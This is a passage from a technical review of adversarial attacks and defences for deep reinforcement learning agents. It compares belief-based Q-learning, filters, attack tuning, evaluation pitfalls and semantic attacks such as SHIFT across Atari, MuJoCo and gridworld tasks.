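Suppose a robot moves along a corridor marked in steps, and the attacker can shift its position reading by at most one step:

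1. The reading is 5, so the robot is at 4, 5 or 6.
2. The robot moves forward one step, so it must now be at 5, 6 or 7.
3. The reading is 5 again, which allows 4, 5 or 6. Only 5 and 6 fit both the reading and the history.

This set of remaining candidates, M, is the agent's belief. Belief-based pessimistic Q-learning, the method of Sun and Zheng, chooses the action

argmax_a min_(m in M) Q(m, a)

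For each action, the agent finds the lowest Q-value among the candidates, then picks the action for which this value is highest. Suppose there is a hole at position 7:

| Action | Q-value at 5 | Q-value at 6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Wait | 6 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary agent acts on the reading of 5 and moves forward, which is disastrous if the robot is really at 6. The belief-based agent waits, which lowers its expected return by 4 if nobody is attacking and the robot really is at 5. CARRL uses a similar rule but considers every state within the budget, including those the agent's history has ruled out.

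For larger tasks, Sun and Zheng trained a recurrent network that outputs 30 guesses about the true state. They tested it on a 10-by-10 map where an agent earns 200 for reaching gold and loses 50 for hitting a bomb and 1 per step. The PGD attack could shift the agent's observed coordinates by up to 0.5, the length of one move. The ordinary DQN agent earned −53, and the belief-based agent earned 176. The worst-case rule alone earned −71 and the history-based guesses alone earned 46, so the agent needed both on this map.

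### Which part provides the protection?

The method uses worst-case reasoning both in the training target for the Q-values and in the choice of actions at test time. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues separated these two uses with a comparison method, PB-GT, which trains under attack and chooses actions by the worst-case rule during training, but learns from the ordinary target. They then tested the Q-values from both methods with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest Q-value for the agent's observation.

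The main test was a 5-by-5 grid with rewards of 10 for gold, −10 for a bomb and −1 for each step, up to 1,000 steps. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the agent's true one. The table gives averages over 500 training runs. "Worst result" is each agent's lowest return across 21 learned attackers and the case with no attack.

| Training | Rule at test time | No attack | Worst result |
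|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Worst-case target | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Worst-case target | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection came from the rule used to choose actions at test time. Switching from the greedy rule to the worst-case rule improved the worst result in 90% of runs with the worst-case target and 76% of runs with PB-GT. With the greedy rule, neither kind of training under attack did much better than ordinary training.

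But the worst-case rule made the agent far too cautious. With no attacker, the agent using the full method ran out of time in 70% of episodes. Its belief still contained between three and four cells on average, and on such a small map one of them was often close to the bomb. In 268 of the 500 runs, the agent did worst when nobody attacked, so this defence can do more harm than any of the attacks it faced.

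Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a budget of a whole cell is too large for such a tiny map, though they haven't tested a larger map. The full method lost much less reward in a continuous version of the grid, where it earned 3.7 without an attack, compared with 4.1 for ordinary training. When an attacker searched for the most harmful of 32 false readings at each step, the full method earned 2.0 and ordinary training earned −20.8.

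The clearest evidence that the protection doesn't depend on special training is a test on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 500. The researchers added only the belief and the worst-case rule to ordinary DQN agents, without retraining them. When the agents chose actions greedily, random noise cut their return to 291 and a random search for harmful perturbations cut it to 300. With the worst-case rule, their return stayed at 500 under both.

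In CartPole, the belief was computed from the simulator's exact equations of motion, so it was guaranteed to contain the true state. A real robot's model is only approximate, so a belief computed from it could exclude the true state. The protection also failed at larger budgets. In a test of two ordinary networks with fixed errors in the pole's angle and speed, the return fell from 500 at a budget of 0.05 to 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15. In the main CartPole test, the rule made each decision about 34 times slower, though a decision still took only about a millisecond. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the rule only when the belief is large or the best actions are nearly tied, but they have not tested this.

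### Simple filters

Some filters need no model of the environment. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) tested several of them on agents for Lunar Lander, which has 8 inputs, and a highway driving task, which has 25. The tests covered 192 combinations of six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence settings (including no defence), with 600 episodes for each combination.

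The score is the agent's average return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the same agent's return without an attack or a filter. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score means the average return was negative. SAC is soft actor-critic, which outputs continuous actions.

| Filter | Lunar Lander, DQN, FGSM | Lunar Lander, SAC, PGD | Highway, SAC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
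| Average of the last 3 observations | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Median of the last 5 observations | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Added random noise | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Clipping of outliers | −0.45 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Detector | −2.02 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

Averaging observations over time did best in Lunar Lander's hardest case, raising SAC's score from 0.59 to 0.75. But it nearly halved the score of the SAC highway agent, which the attack had not harmed, although Mohan and colleagues call its performance consistently strong. An average of recent observations lags behind the true state, so a car that steers by it may react too late.

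In Lunar Lander, clipping and the detector did far more damage than the attacks. Both defenses treat unusual observations as suspect, but a lander's speed and angle can change quickly during normal flight. The detector replaces a suspect observation with the last one it classified as clean, so after a false alarm the agent acts on an outdated observation.

Both tasks are small, and the results may not carry over to images. Rounding, for example, may do less harm to a picture than to eight precise measurements. The PPO highway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and filter, which suggests that its return hardly depended on what it observed. The attacks also used only the policy's gradients and didn't account for the filter, so even the good scores may be too high.

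### When the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker who doesn't know about a detector has no reason to avoid triggering it. FGSM, for example, changes the action as strongly as it can, even if a much smaller change would be enough. A detector that catches FGSM may therefore rely on features the attacker could easily remove. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for the perturbation that does the most harm while keeping the detector's score below its threshold.

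Against visual foresight, for example, an attacker could change action probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 to 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15. A DQN agent then picks a different action, although D is only 0.06. A threshold low enough to catch this might also react to ordinary prediction errors. The detector still limits the attacker, since actions with such close probabilities often have similar value. The test should measure how much harm the attacker can still do within that limit.

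Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about their defence, visual foresight, and left attackers who did know about it as an open problem. They argued that fooling the predictor as well as the agent would require perturbing earlier frames, which would make the attack easier to spot. But a universal perturbation is already in those frames, and one defeated visual foresight in Pong even though its designers were not targeting that defence.

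Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) found in *Illusory Attacks* that automated methods or people could detect existing observation attacks. They then trained attacks with a limit on how statistically detectable the false observations could be. These attacks still did harm but were much harder for automated methods to detect, and a small study suggested that they were also much harder for people to detect.

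A defence can also look stronger than it is when attackers can't see its internal state. On the 5-by-5 grid, the full belief-based method had an average return of −159 against attackers that were trained against it but saw only the agent's true position. When Venkatesh and colleagues trained new attackers that could also see the agent's belief, the average return fell to −435.

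## Do the defences hold when they are attacked harder?

Apart from the certificates, every robustness figure so far comes from the strongest attack tried, so it is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. How close it is to the worst case depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence, and they were often the people who designed it.

### One defence, four attacks

The table shows the average returns that Sun and colleagues reported under four increasingly elaborate attacks for agents trained with SA-PPO's smoothness penalty. The last column shows the return of undefended agents under the most elaborate attack.

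| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Undefended, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 | −356 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | −2,580 |

The results for the first three attacks match those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, so the agents appear to be the same. However, the effort put into each attack differed. Each Robust Sarsa figure is the lowest from 30 attackers, each SA-RL figure is the lowest from 100 to 200, and each PA-AD figure is the lowest from 50.

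Under the MAD attack, SA-PPO kept at least 70% of its return in every task. Under the stronger PA-AD attack, it kept 69% in HalfCheetah and 23% in both Hopper and Walker2d, and in Ant the robot ran backwards. The defence still helped against PA-AD in HalfCheetah, where the undefended agent's return was negative, but in Walker2d it raised the return by only 238 points.

A later test can also miss a stronger attack found earlier. The 2020 paper that introduced SA-PPO lists a Walker2d agent with the same natural return, 4,487, and a return of 2,076 under the worst of five attacks. If this is the same agent, the 2021 test used far more attackers but produced no attack as strong.

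### The 2026 re-test

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues compared six defences in their paper on adversarial importance sampling. They trained new agents because the published ones load only with their original code and an outdated version of MuJoCo. All six methods used PPO, 2 million training steps and a network with two layers of 64 units. They call the SA-PPO penalty SA-Reg and their own method Advis. They tested each method on its own, whereas earlier studies had added the SA-PPO penalty to the others.

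Three of the attacks have to be trained. Andam and colleagues tried 144 combinations of training settings for Robust Sarsa, 200 for SA-RL and 432 for PA-AD, and trained three attackers with each combination. This produced 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes. In a companion paper on constrained training, they put the computing time at 1,382 processor-hours for one method on one task, or about 58 days on a single core.

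Each cell gives the natural return, then the return under the most damaging attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
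| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. SA-Reg kept 77% of its return in HalfCheetah but 7% in Walker2d. Mohan and colleagues also found that the value of a defence depends heavily on the task and the policy. In Hopper, four of the six methods ended below the return of about 1,000 that a robot earns by standing still.

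Advis did best under attack in all three tasks, but its natural return (the return without an attacker) was the lowest in Hopper and the second lowest in Walker2d. WocaR-RL had the highest natural return in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the lowest return under attack in both.

PA-AD, the newest attack, did the most damage in only one of the 18 pairings of method and task. Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan ahead, did the most in 10 and SA-RL in seven, though some of the differences were tiny. In Walker2d, PA-ATLA scored 4,701 points under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. PA-AD may have done badly because the re-test left out Ant, which has the most inputs and gave PA-AD its largest advantage in earlier tests. Andam and colleagues also describe PA-AD's search for each perturbation as a single FGSM step, which can miss perturbations that a longer search would find.

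### Attack settings have to be tuned for each defence

Andam and colleagues used the 432 PA-AD settings to check whether the same settings work against every defence. For each of six defences, they listed the 5% of settings that produced the strongest attackers, about 22 per list. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so the best settings against one defence were seldom among the best against another.

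Borrowed attacker settings can therefore make a defence look better than it is. Sun and colleagues took the settings for their SA-RL attackers from ordinary PPO training, so the returns they report for PA-ATLA under SA-RL may be too high.

The number of settings matters for a similar reason. Suppose 1% of settings produce an attacker that ruins a given agent. A test with 30 randomly chosen settings would miss all of these damaging settings 74% of the time, and a test with 200 would miss them all 13% of the time.

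A full grid may not always be necessary. Against PA-ATLA agents, Andam and colleagues also tried random samples of 7, 14, 28 or 56 Robust Sarsa settings. No sample produced a stronger attacker than the best one from the full grid of 144 settings, but the larger samples came closer.

### Why averages hide the worst attacker

Suppose five attackers leave two agents with these (invented) returns:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Attacker 5 | Mean | Worst two | Minimum |
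|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5,000 | 4,900 | 4,800 | 4,700 | 100 | 3,900 | 2,400 | 100 |
| Agent B | 3,600 | 3,500 | 3,400 | 3,300 | 3,200 | 3,400 | 3,250 | 3,200 |

Agent B is safer because it has the higher minimum and the higher average over the worst two attackers. Agent A has the higher mean and median, but a real attacker isn't drawn at random from the five, and anyone who can find the fifth one will use it.

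That second figure is what Andam and colleagues call conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over a chosen share of the most damaging attackers, here 40%. They found the same pattern in five real agents facing 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent ranked first by both mean and median return failed badly against some attackers, while a lower-ranked agent never did.

The share of attackers included in the average can change the ranking. In Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, which is about 47 of the 2,328. SA-Reg did better when it covered more, up to 10%, the largest share examined. SA-Reg's return of 401 thus reflects a small group of very effective attackers, and those are the ones that matter for a machine that could injure someone. Tail averages, unlike the minimum, also depend on how many weak attackers the grid includes.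 Adding a hundred useless ones would improve every tail average without making any agent safer.

The minimum can be low partly by chance, however. In the 2021 tests, each average covered 50 episodes, and SA-PPO's Walker2d return under SA-RL had a standard deviation of 1,136 between episodes. An average like that is typically off by about 160 points, so the lowest of a hundred such averages will tend to be too low. Averaging over 1,000 episodes would reduce the typical error to about 36 points.

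Averaging over episodes can also hide failures. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the episodes before averaging. If a robot earns 4,000 in 80% of episodes and falls immediately in the rest, earning nothing, its ordinary mean is 3,200 but its interquartile mean is 4,000. Their figures can therefore miss occasional disasters, even though they are measured against the worst attacker.

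### Errors in shared code

Researchers in this field often build on each other's programs. The WocaR-RL code extends the ATLA code, which extends the SA-PPO code. While rewriting these methods, Andam and colleagues found an error in the SA-PPO code that all the later programs they examined had inherited.

The error is in the random noise that starts the penalty's gradient search. The published code makes this noise far too small when the budget is small, as it is early in training. The search then barely moves from its starting point, and the penalty it computes is too low. Power iteration, a different search method, estimated the worst case better in one step than the gradient search did in ten.

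The published returns are still those of the agents that researchers trained, but some of those agents received less robustness training than the papers describe. Andam and colleagues don't report how much correcting the error changes an agent's robustness.

They also found places where the code differs from the paper. The WocaR-RL code leaves out the extra weight for states where a wrong action could do more harm. It also uses a budget of 0.01 in every task to work out which actions an attacker could force, although the usual test budgets for the robots are between 0.05 and 0.15. The RADIAL code minimises a different loss from the one in its paper. The new versions follow the papers more closely, so they aren't exactly the methods that produced the original results.

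### How much weight the re-test can bear

The most serious limitation is that Andam and colleagues removed the SA-PPO penalty from methods that had relied on it. In their companion paper, they restore the penalty and use the same number of attackers. The table gives the return under the most damaging attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
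| WocaR-RL with the penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with the penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

With the smoothness penalty, WocaR-RL and RADIAL both did better than Advis in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Liang and colleagues included this kind of penalty in their published version of WocaR-RL, so its collapse from 5,666 to −89 without one is not evidence against the published method. Removing the penalties shows how much each method achieves by itself, and WocaR-RL achieved very little.

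ATLA was also at a disadvantage because the re-tested version lacked the memory and penalty used in the strongest published version. The closest published match is the plain ATLA agent from 2021, whose lowest returns were 2,170 in HalfCheetah and 2,213 in Walker2d, compared with 343 and 222 in the re-test. The 2021 agents trained for 5 million steps and the re-tested ones for only 2 million, so the larger set of attackers may explain only part of the drop.

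Advis had some advantages in the comparison, which its designers ran themselves. It collected experience from five copies of the simulator at once, while the other methods used two, and the designers searched more combinations of training settings for it than for SA-Reg or RADIAL. Advis also did better in their additional tests, but some of the margins were small. With A3C instead of PPO, its lowest return in Hopper under Robust Sarsa was 996, against 992 for SA-Reg.

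Its protection also weakened quickly as the budget grew. In Walker2d, the lowest return under Robust Sarsa fell from 3,190 at the usual budget of 0.05 to 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.10.

The networks were small, though no smaller than those in the 2021 study. The main experiments covered three robots with at most 17 inputs and no image-based agents, so the results don't show how well Atari defences would withstand thousands of attackers. The main comparison also lacks an undefended agent, so when an agent keeps 401 points, it is hard to tell whether its defence helped a little or not at all.

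### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

An agent can survive an attack even though a harmful perturbation exists. One cause is gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as a network having gradients that are not useful for finding adversarial examples. If a defence rounds every input to one decimal place, for example, an input of 0.549 becomes 0.5. A tiny change to the input doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input as it is. Yet raising the input by 0.002 would round it to 0.6. The paper warns that a defence may depend on gradient masking even when its designers have tried to avoid it.

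One warning sign is an attack that does less harm than random noise of the same size. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 results include agents trained against a critic attack.

| Task | No attack | Critic attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,755 | 2,681 | 2,265 |
| Walker2d | 4,058 | 4,058 | 2,840 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,241 | 5,440 | 2,910 |
| Ant | 3,469 | 3,469 | 2,346 |

Random noise did more damage than the critic attack in all four tasks. In Walker2d and Ant, the critic attack left the standard deviation unchanged, so either it had no effect or the table contains a copying error. Gradient masking is one possible explanation, though Zhang and colleagues don't discuss it here. The agents may instead have learned to resist this one attack while remaining sensitive to other changes.

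Another sign is an attack that works better when the attacker computes it on a copy of the victim. Under MAD, the SA-PPO agent in Ant earned 4,662 when the attacker used the agent's own gradients and 4,079 when the attacker used a network trained to imitate the agent. The attack was otherwise the same, so the agent's own gradients seem to have been less useful to the attacker.

SA-RL avoids the problem because it never uses the victim's gradients. Testing a defended agent with perturbations computed on an undefended one may take less compute. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes evidence that adversarially trained agents and ordinary agents are most sensitive in similar directions. If so, perturbations in these directions could harm both.

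Randomness in the defence can mislead an attacker in much the same way, as happened when ordinary PGD was used against the noisy agents of Sun, Gao and Weng.

### Differences between training runs

Training with the same method twice can produce one robust agent and one fragile one, because the random starting weights and the agent's early experience differ. Reporting only the best run can therefore make a method look much better than it usually is. For example, if the returns of 21 agents under attack were drawn at random, uniformly between 500 and 3,500, the median return would on average be about 2,000 and the best about 3,360.

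Zhang and colleagues avoided this by reporting the median agent of the 21 they trained with each method. However, they ranked the agents using only random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and then ran SA-RL on the median agent. The median agent under these weaker attacks may not be the median under SA-RL.

Andam and colleagues trained with three random seeds but reported the training settings that did best against the full set of attackers. They used the same attackers to choose the agents and to score them, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic for every method. Their figures are best read as what each method can achieve after careful tuning, and someone who trains a single agent with the published settings should expect lower scores.

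### What a credible test must include

- **Attacks of several kinds.** The test needs attackers that learn over whole episodes, with and without the victim's gradients, as well as Robust Sarsa and random noise. If the defence has a filter or a memory, some attackers should be able to see its internal state.
- **Attackers tuned for each defence.** The testers should publish every setting they searched, so that others can judge how hard they tried.
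- **The worst result.** Each agent needs its minimum return, a tail average and the share of episodes that end in disaster. The lowest-scoring attackers should play a fresh set of episodes to rule out bad luck.
- **Several training runs.** The report should show the spread between them. One set of attackers should select the agents and a separate set should score them.
- **Fair comparisons.** Each rival defence should keep the penalties it was published with and receive the same effort in tuning. An undefended agent should face the same attackers.
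- **More than one budget.** The strongest attack with a large budget is at least as harmful as the strongest with a small one. If the measured return rises clearly as the budget grows, the attack has failed.
- **Public agents.** The weights should be in a format that other programs can load. Other researchers can then attack the same agent, and each stronger attack will bring the published figure closer to the true worst case.

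## Does protection inside a norm bound carry over to other changes?

Most of the defences so far aim to protect an agent against every input change inside a norm ball. The ball is convenient because a gradient search can easily stay inside it and output bounds can cover all of it. But a tilted camera or a change in lighting can alter many pixels by far more than 1/255, and an attacker may not be able to edit pixels at all. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a pedestrian can change what a driverless car sees by moving around, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

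Some changes outside the norm bound, such as brightening the picture, don't affect the right action, so a robust agent should ignore them. Others, such as removing a pedestrian from the picture, make one situation look like another.

### Where defended agents remain sensitive

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by SA-DDQN, a close relative of SA-DQN. For each agent, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner method to find the smallest perturbation that changed its preferred action while staying within 1/255, the bound SA-DDQN trains for. The method found such perturbations for the SA-DDQN agents too. This doesn't contradict their robustness certificates, because the proofs succeed only at some time steps.

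Korkmaz then broke the perturbations down into spatial frequencies. A pattern that alternates between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next has a high frequency, while a pattern that brightens half the screen has a low one. The energy at frequency f is

E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|²

where F is the Fourier transform of the perturbation, and the sum covers every horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v whose larger value is f. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for defended agents had more of their energy at low frequencies. This suggests that a broad, smooth change might harm these agents, but every perturbation in the test was still inside the ball.

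In another test, Korkmaz turned one pixel at a time black and recorded how much Q-value the agent lost if it then chose a different action. Dividing the l_1 norm of these losses by their l_2 norm measures how widely they were spread over the screen. The ratio is √n if n pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter. In Pong, it was 49.8 for the ordinary agent and 2.0 for the defended one, as if the first were sensitive to about 2,480 pixels and the second to four. The defended agent also had a lower ratio in the other three games, for example 20.5 compared with 53.7 in Freeway.

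Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates others. But the ratio doesn't measure the size of the losses, so an agent with a few sensitive pixels could still be the more robust one.

### Brightness, blur and a shifted view

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested larger changes that require no knowledge of the agent. One adjusts brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel value s with αs + β. The others blur, rotate or shift the image, distort its perspective, or add compression artefacts.

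These simple changes did about as much damage to ordinary agents as Carlini–Wagner perturbations. In Pong, the agent scored −21 when the image was shifted two pixels along one axis and one along the other, and −20.6 when it was rotated 3 degrees. Korkmaz set the strength of each change separately for each game, so an attacker might need some trial and error to match these results.

The next table compares ordinary agents with two kinds of defended agent. Each number is the share of the possible loss that the agent suffered, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest score the game allows. Settings are listed first for BankHeist, then for Pong.

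| Change | Settings | BankHeist: ordinary | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 1.2s + 40; 1.7s + 40 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 5 × 5; 3 × 3 pixels | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.4°; 3° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift in pixels | (1, 1); (2, 1) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
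| Compression artefacts | – | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every agent collapsed, so the table shows that the defences gave little protection, but not that they made things worse. The clearest difference was in BankHeist, where blur hardly affected the defended SA-DDQN agent.

Korkmaz's stronger claim, that ordinary agents are more robust to natural changes, comes from varying the strength of the brightening. Values of β from 3.1 to 20 made the adversarially trained agent collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. The paper's other settings imply a scale from 0 to 255, so the smallest of these changes brightens every pixel by about three grey levels. This change is also norm-bounded, at about three times the training budget, and it has the lowest possible spatial frequency, which fits the 2021 finding. The ordinary agent is insensitive to uniform brightening,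 but it is not robust to changes of this size in general, since PGD can ruin its score with a budget of 1/255.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* later repeated four of Korkmaz's changes, using a rotation of 1 degree and a shift of one pixel, and got mixed results. The table gives the returns.

| Change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN |
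|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN did better than the ordinary agent under brightness and blur in both games, but worse under rotation and shift in Freeway. Most of these averages have a standard deviation of zero, so the repeated episodes probably played out the same way, and each average may amount to a single episode. The two studies show that protection against small perturbations doesn't reliably extend to natural changes. Whether it makes an agent more vulnerable to them depends on the game, the change and its strength.

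### Observations with a different meaning

The same 2025 paper introduced SHIFT, an attack that changes what an image means, for example by removing the pedestrians from a crossing in a driving simulator. Its designers include Sun and Zheng, who also built one of the defences it defeats. The designers argue that recent defences looked strong because norm-bounded attacks barely change an image's meaning. Even with a budget of 15/255, where its noise is visible, PGD leaves the pedestrians in place, so a denoiser can restore the image.

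SHIFT works as follows:

1. Before the attack, a diffusion model learns from ordinary play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. This model needs no information about the victim.
2. During the attack, the model generates a false frame s̃ in five steps. The attacker adjusts the frame along the way to lower Q(s, π(s̃)), the quantity that a critic attack minimises. This stage uses the victim's policy and Q-values.
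3. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild real frames, checks the result. It rebuilds unrealistic frames badly, so the attacker also adjusts the frame to reduce the rebuilding error.

One version, SHIFT-O, generates each frame from the true history, and the result stays close to the real scene. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the agent has already seen. It can build a consistent but imaginary episode in which, for example, the car has already passed the crossing.

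The table gives average returns over ten episodes with an attack at every step. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN use regularised training, while DP-DQN and DMBP clean each frame with a diffusion model. Without an attack, the ordinary DQN agent earned 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong: SHIFT-O | Pong: SHIFT-I | Freeway: SHIFT-O | Freeway: SHIFT-I | Driving: SHIFT-O | Driving: SHIFT-I |
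|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In the driving task, all three agents with regularised training did worse than the undefended DQN agent. They may have scored somewhat lower even without an attack, but we can't check this because the comparison gives an unattacked score only for DQN. In Freeway, the three agents did better than DQN, but none beat the score of about 21 that an agent earns by always moving forward.

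The results for DP-DQN in Freeway best support the designers' argument. The agent earned a return of 29.0 under PA-AD with a budget of 15/255, which changed its action at about 10% of steps, while it earned 10.6 under SHIFT-I, which changed its action at 51% of steps. The pattern was similar in a highway task with continuous actions, where an agent protected by DMBP earned 16.8 under MAD and 4.4 under SHIFT-O.

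However, SHIFT is a much more powerful attacker than the earlier ones because it can replace an observation with any plausible image. If a realistic image shows an empty crossing, training can't teach an agent to brake from that image alone. The low returns therefore don't show that the defences failed at their intended task, but they do show that withstanding noise of 15/255 is weak evidence of general robustness.

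The attack also has limits. Under SHIFT-O, a pedestrian may vanish between two frames, which an agent with a good memory could notice. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps but drifts from the truth, so a single accurate observation could expose it. Each false frame takes about 0.2 seconds to generate, which the designers consider fast enough for real-time use, but an Atari agent typically acts every 0.067 seconds.

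### Changing the world instead of the observation

An attacker can also cause failures while every observation stays accurate. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. One policy controlled both cooks. Before an episode began, the attacker could make up to three changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. All of these situations could arise in normal play.

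The table gives scores in four of the six kitchens, first without an attack and then with one. The ordinary agent trained by self-play and received extra training time.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cross | Double Rings | Clear Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 342 / 37 | 400 / 5 | 325 / 39 | 550 / 5 |
| RADIAL | 274 / 103 | 288 / 51 | 205 / 15 | 304 / 25 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 312 / 221 | 392 / 91 | 304 / 154 | 540 / 114 |
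| BAT | 373 / 197 | 460 / 196 | 373 / 138 | 612 / 248 |

Under attack, the agent trained with RADIAL to withstand l_infinity perturbations of up to 1/255 did better than the ordinary agent in five of the six kitchens. Some protection therefore carried over to a very different kind of change, but the scores were still low. Training in varied kitchens worked better than RADIAL in all six.

BAT (boosted adversarial training) starts from a trained agent. It first teaches the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original one, because an agent that never serves soup there gets no reward to learn from. It then continues ordinary reinforcement learning in a mixture of original and altered kitchens. BAT also raised the agent's score when there was no attack, probably because the agent saw more varied situations.

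Another agent's behaviour can also create harmful observations. Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies for games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker and cross a finish line. They kept the runner's policy fixed and trained the blocker with PPO to beat it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had needed. The normal blocker won 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

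To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, replacing it with a typical starting position. This "blind" runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, which shows that the blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain those wins, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. But the blind runner did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%.

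Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner. The runners had no norm-bounded training, so the study doesn't show whether such training would have helped. But a blocker on the floor changes the joint positions the runner observes by far more than the usual norm bounds allow, so no certificate for those bounds would apply.

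### What norm bounds are good for

One argument for norm bounds is that they make proofs possible. This is largely right, since every certificate in this field starts from a precisely defined set of perturbations. The set of all realistic images with a different meaning is much harder to define, and SHIFT could only approximate it with a trained network.

In practice, testing two agents under the same norm bound, epsilon, isn't enough to make their results comparable. Mohan and colleagues describe robustness evaluation in reinforcement learning as fragmented, with custom code, inconsistent procedures and no widely adopted benchmark.

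The same epsilon can also affect an agent very differently depending on which input is changed. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added a constant error of 0.4 to one Hopper input at a time. The agent scored 3,548 without the error, 3,584 with the error in the torso's angle, and 415 with the error in the speed at which the torso turns.

Their own limits, for input i in state s, depend on how much return the user is willing to lose:

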